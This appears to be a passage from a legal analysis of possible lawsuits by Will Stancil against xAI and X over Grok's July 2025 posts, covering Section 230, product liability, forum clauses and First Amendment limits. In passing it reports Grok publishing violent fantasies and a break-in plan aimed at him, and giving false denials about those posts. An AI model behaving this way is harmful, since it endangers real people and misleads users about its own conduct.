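Stancil suggested a lawsuit while Grok was still posting about him. On 8 July 2025 he invited lawyers to sue X and "do some really fun discovery" on why Grok had suddenly begun publishing violent fantasies about members of the public, Morrow and Eadicicco reported. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. It could have given Stancil the logs and code history that xAI has kept private, which could have shown what had changed.

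On 9 July, Stancil told KARE 11 that he was considering a suit against Musk and X, according to TheWrap. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported on 10 July that he was considering legal action against xAI, and MPR News reported on 11 July that he was in the "beginning phases" of pursuing it. News and web searches up to December 2026 found no lawsuit, settlement or later statement from him. The searches did not cover court dockets, so he may have filed a suit that went unreported.

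A plaintiff usually gets full discovery only if the case survives a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true. If a judge denied that motion, Stancil could learn a good deal about Grok without winning at trial.

### When he could sue

Minnesota's time limits for suing depend on the type of claim. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 541. Limitation of Time, Commencing Actions* sets a limit of two years for libel, assault or another "tort resulting in personal injury". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim damages. The limit is four years for strict product liability, which does not require proof that the maker was careless, and six years for injuries to a person or a person's rights that the statute does not list elsewhere.

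Those periods end in July 2027, 2029 and 2031 if counted from 8 July 2025, so all three were still open in December 2026. Lawyers could argue about which one covers a claim for emotional distress, so July 2027 is the safe deadline to assume.

Waiting for the later dates would also be risky because Texas law might apply. Under the Minnesota statute, a claim based on another state's law is normally subject to that state's time limit, unless the court finds the result unfair. Texas generally allows two years to sue for personal injury, including injury from a defective product.

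### X's terms and the fights over Texas

Stancil is an X user, and since 15 November 2024 X's terms have required users to sue in the federal Northern District of Texas or the state courts of Tarrant County, under Texas law, according to KERA News' *Want to sue X* (2024). David Taylor, who teaches contract law at Southern Methodist University, told the station that such clauses are common and legal as long as the chosen court is reasonable.

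A newer version of X's terms took effect on 9 October 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, the user must go to individual arbitration before a retired federal judge in Tarrant County if the Texas clause fails. The terms also set a one-year limit for federal claims, though Stancil's likely claims fall under state law. Users who break the terms may owe damages of $15,000 per million posts, but this has no bearing on what X might owe Stancil.

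The clearest test of the Texas clause so far is a lawsuit by Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk. She sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised pictures that Grok had made of her at other users' request. xAI almost immediately countersued, saying that she had broken X's terms by not suing in Texas. She replied that the terms did not apply because she was suing over images made without her consent, not over her own use of X (Nolan, 2026, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*).

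Stancil could make the same argument, but his position is slightly weaker because he joined some of the threads and questioned Grok himself. The 2026 wording also covers disputes arising from any content, "whether your or others' Content", according to ConductAtlas. If Stancil was still using X when that version took effect, X could try to hold him to it.

Judges have split on where such cases belong. A federal court in New York ordered St. Clair's case moved to Texas, and in July 2026 a judge there refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In California, a federal judge declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over similar images, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. Another California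 judge kept a Grok user's privacy suit in the state because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not draw enough attention to the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling may not help Stancil, because it concerned Grok's own screens and not X's.

These decisions are procedural and do not determine whether xAI is liable. The location could still matter because Republican presidents appointed ten of the Northern District's eleven active judges, and Nolan notes that plaintiffs there can influence which judge they get by choosing where in the district to file.

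### Section 230 and who wrote the posts

Wherever he sued, Stancil would probably first have to deal with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Under the law, a service may not be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a user threatens someone on X, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not X. The requests about Stancil also count as content supplied by others, because users wrote them.

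Grok's replies are different, because Grok wrote them and xAI makes Grok. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, has said that a company loses its immunity if it helps create the content. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes him alongside Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, who argues that chatbots express their developers' editorial framing and that the developers therefore at least partly create what a chatbot writes. The law professor Eugene Volokh adds the practical objection that immunity could leave someone libelled by a chatbot with nobody to sue.

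The opposing argument is that users asked for the posts. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an article by the lawyer Louis Shaheen, who concludes that the law's wording protects chatbot companies because the output stems from users' prompts. Shaheen still considers that much immunity harmful. Another lawyer, Graham Ryan, expects courts to refuse immunity where an AI system materially contributes to the content.

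Ryan's approach fits the break-in thread better, because Grok wrote the plan in response to a short request. The "roast" threads are less clear, because users dictated more of what Grok wrote. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that the law might treat a model and its user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

A ruling on Meta's advertising tools gives Stancil some support. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit against Meta by investors who had lost money in a penny-stock fraud. The investors alleged that the scammers had made their advertisements with Meta's generative AI tools, and that allegation was enough to defeat Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). Grok did more than Meta's tools, since it wrote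 the replies and posted them from its own account. But the Meta case is about fraud, and the judge decided only that it could continue.

xAI has since taken the position that users are responsible. In July 2026 it took a man from South Carolina to court, alleging that he had made child sexual abuse material with Grok, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*, reported. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* describes a complaint that opens with a post by Musk, in which he warned that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI argues that the man manipulated the chatbot.

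The company would presumably say the same about the users who targeted Stancil, but less convincingly, because xAI had already blamed its own code for Grok's behaviour that day. Miers thinks liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards, but by xAI's own account its safeguards were not working properly. The South Carolina case also involves images that are illegal even to make, whereas much violent writing about an adult is legal.

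Stancil could sue the users too. He would probably need X's records to identify them, and some may have no money to pay damages.

### Missing guardrails as a product defect

Even if Section 230 did not protect xAI, Stancil would still have to show that the company had wronged him in a way the law recognises. Butler proposes a claim based on product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product.

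Butler's model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. Conway also allowed a negligence claim, reasoning that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

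Butler thinks this reasoning would suit a case like Stancil's. Pursuing each abusive user separately is slow, and it happens after the damage. The threat of a product suit might instead push xAI to build better filters in advance. Butler also spent 20 minutes trying to get sexual images out of Grok and failed, which suggests that xAI could restrict the chatbot when it wanted to. (The flood of sexualised images a few months later suggests that those restrictions did not last.)

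This slightly overstates the strength of *Garcia*. Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true and decided only that the case could go on. The parties later settled, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested her reasoning.

The alleged defect is also different, because Stancil objects to what Grok said, whereas an app can lack an age check whatever its chatbot says. That brings his claim close to the "ideas or expressions" that Conway left out. Goldman, a severe critic of the ruling, considers her distinction illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression.

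xAI's explanation could help Stancil here. An update that accidentally revives discarded instructions is a software fault, and it is hard to describe it as an idea. His lawyers could build the case on how xAI tested the update and on the lack of an effective check on outgoing replies. Stancil's own argument, that Musk made a deliberate policy decision about Grok, is riskier in this respect, because a decision about how a chatbot should talk looks more like an editorial choice. It would be more useful for proving that xAI knew of the danger. US courts generally let a plaintiff plead both versions and see which one discovery supports.

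St. Clair's suit also calls Grok a defective product. In *Defective by Design*, Baldocchi explains that under New York law St. Clair would have to show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. The jury then weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. The reply bot of 8 July would do badly on a test like this. Letting it plan a burglary had no obvious use, and xAI says it fixed the problem by deleting some instructions and reorganising code, so a safer design was evidently available.

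The women's class action, *Doe v. X.AI*, makes a similar claim. It alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and failed to put safeguards in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In one way both cases are closer to Stancil's than *Garcia*, because the plaintiffs are people whom Grok's output was about, while Garcia's son was using the app himself. But these plaintiffs are suing over sexualised pictures. Publishing such pictures of a real person without consent is a federal crime, and that law does not cover written fantasies. Neither case is known to have produced a ruling on whether Grok is defective.

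Most of the newer cases against xAI are about images too. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok makes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, has brought a High Court claim over sexualised images that users generated. A separate US class action over child abuse images added plaintiffs in July 2026 and also names the image-model developer Stability AI, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs alleging CSAM* (2026). In November, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported suits by two Democratic attorneys general against several of Musk's companies. No court has yet accepted these allegations, and a win for any of these plaintiffs would not settle whether a company must pay for violent text.

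### Free speech, threats and instructions

The First Amendment can block a suit for damages as well as a criminal charge. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that courts had consistently used it to dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, agrees that much precedent supports them.

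Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech, at least at that stage. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman says more bluntly that words strung together are the definition of speech. He is probably right, and Stancil would be unwise to rely on a court deciding otherwise.

xAI would have a difficulty of its own. To use Section 230 it would have to say that the words came from users, but to claim the First Amendment as a speaker it would have to say that they were its own. The *Garcia* defendants avoided the problem by relying on their users' right to receive the chatbot's words, which Conway allowed them to do. This would be an awkward argument about Stancil, because the people with the right to receive the posts would be the ones asking how to attack him.

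The First Amendment does not protect true threats. The Supreme Court set out the test for them in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) and *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). The statement must convey a serious intent to commit unlawful violence, which excludes jokes and exaggeration. The speaker must also have been at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat. *Counterman* was a criminal case about a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages.

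Grok's posts fit this test poorly. They frightened Stancil, but few readers would have thought that Grok was about to attack him, and the posts did not express a plan by xAI. The company's best-documented lapse is its delay in switching the bot off after staff noticed bad replies. If the staff had already seen the posts about Stancil, he would have a better argument that xAI was reckless, but he would still have to show a serious threat.

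Other cases deal with speech that helps someone commit a crime. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a person may advocate breaking the law unless the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. Practical instructions can lose that protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court held that detailed instructions given with that intent were assistance and not just advocacy.

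Grok's break-in plan was worse than the manual in one respect, because it targeted a particular man. But there is no sign that xAI wanted anyone to use the plan. Nobody is known to have used it either, and it is hard to sue someone for assisting a crime if no crime took place.

In The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), Stanford Law School professor Nate Persily thought that broad limits on hateful but legal chatbot output would be unconstitutional, but that a libel claim over a chatbot's output might succeed. He also asked whether Grok's posts came from mass prodding by users or from flawed instructions. xAI said a day later that they came from both.

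### Fear without physical injury

The weakest point in Stancil's case is probably that he was not physically injured, whereas Garcia's son had died. US courts usually require bodily harm or property damage in negligence and product liability cases, and they allow claims for fear or distress alone only in narrow circumstances.

Stancil could instead sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. This does not require a physical attack, but he would have to prove that xAI's conduct was extreme and outrageous and that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim of this kind. According to Goldman, Conway did not find the defendant's conduct outrageous, and held that any such conduct was directed at Garcia's son and not at her. The posts about Stancil were directed at him, but he would still have to show that xAI's conduct was outrageous, and xAI would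 have a good defense if the update was accidental.

### A route to discovery

The ruling most useful for Stancil's original purpose came on 24 July 2026, when Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

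Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Most of the known posts about Stancil were fantasies or advice, so he could not simply copy Starbuck's claim, though he might be able to use part of the method. Starbuck says Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and that he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory sensational but, without any discovery, would not rule out that an AI tool can review its own programming.

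That is generous to chatbots, as Grok's false denials about Stancil show. But a judge who took the same approach might let Stancil cite Grok's reply about "Elon's recent tweaks" in his complaint. xAI's public admission that a faulty update changed the bot's behaviour would support his complaint much better. Adams's decision does not bind a court in Minnesota or Texas, and it came at the same early stage as *Garcia*.

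Even if a suit got this far, the public might not learn why Grok changed. The *Garcia* settlement is confidential, and a similar settlement with xAI could compensate Stancil while keeping the company's records private.
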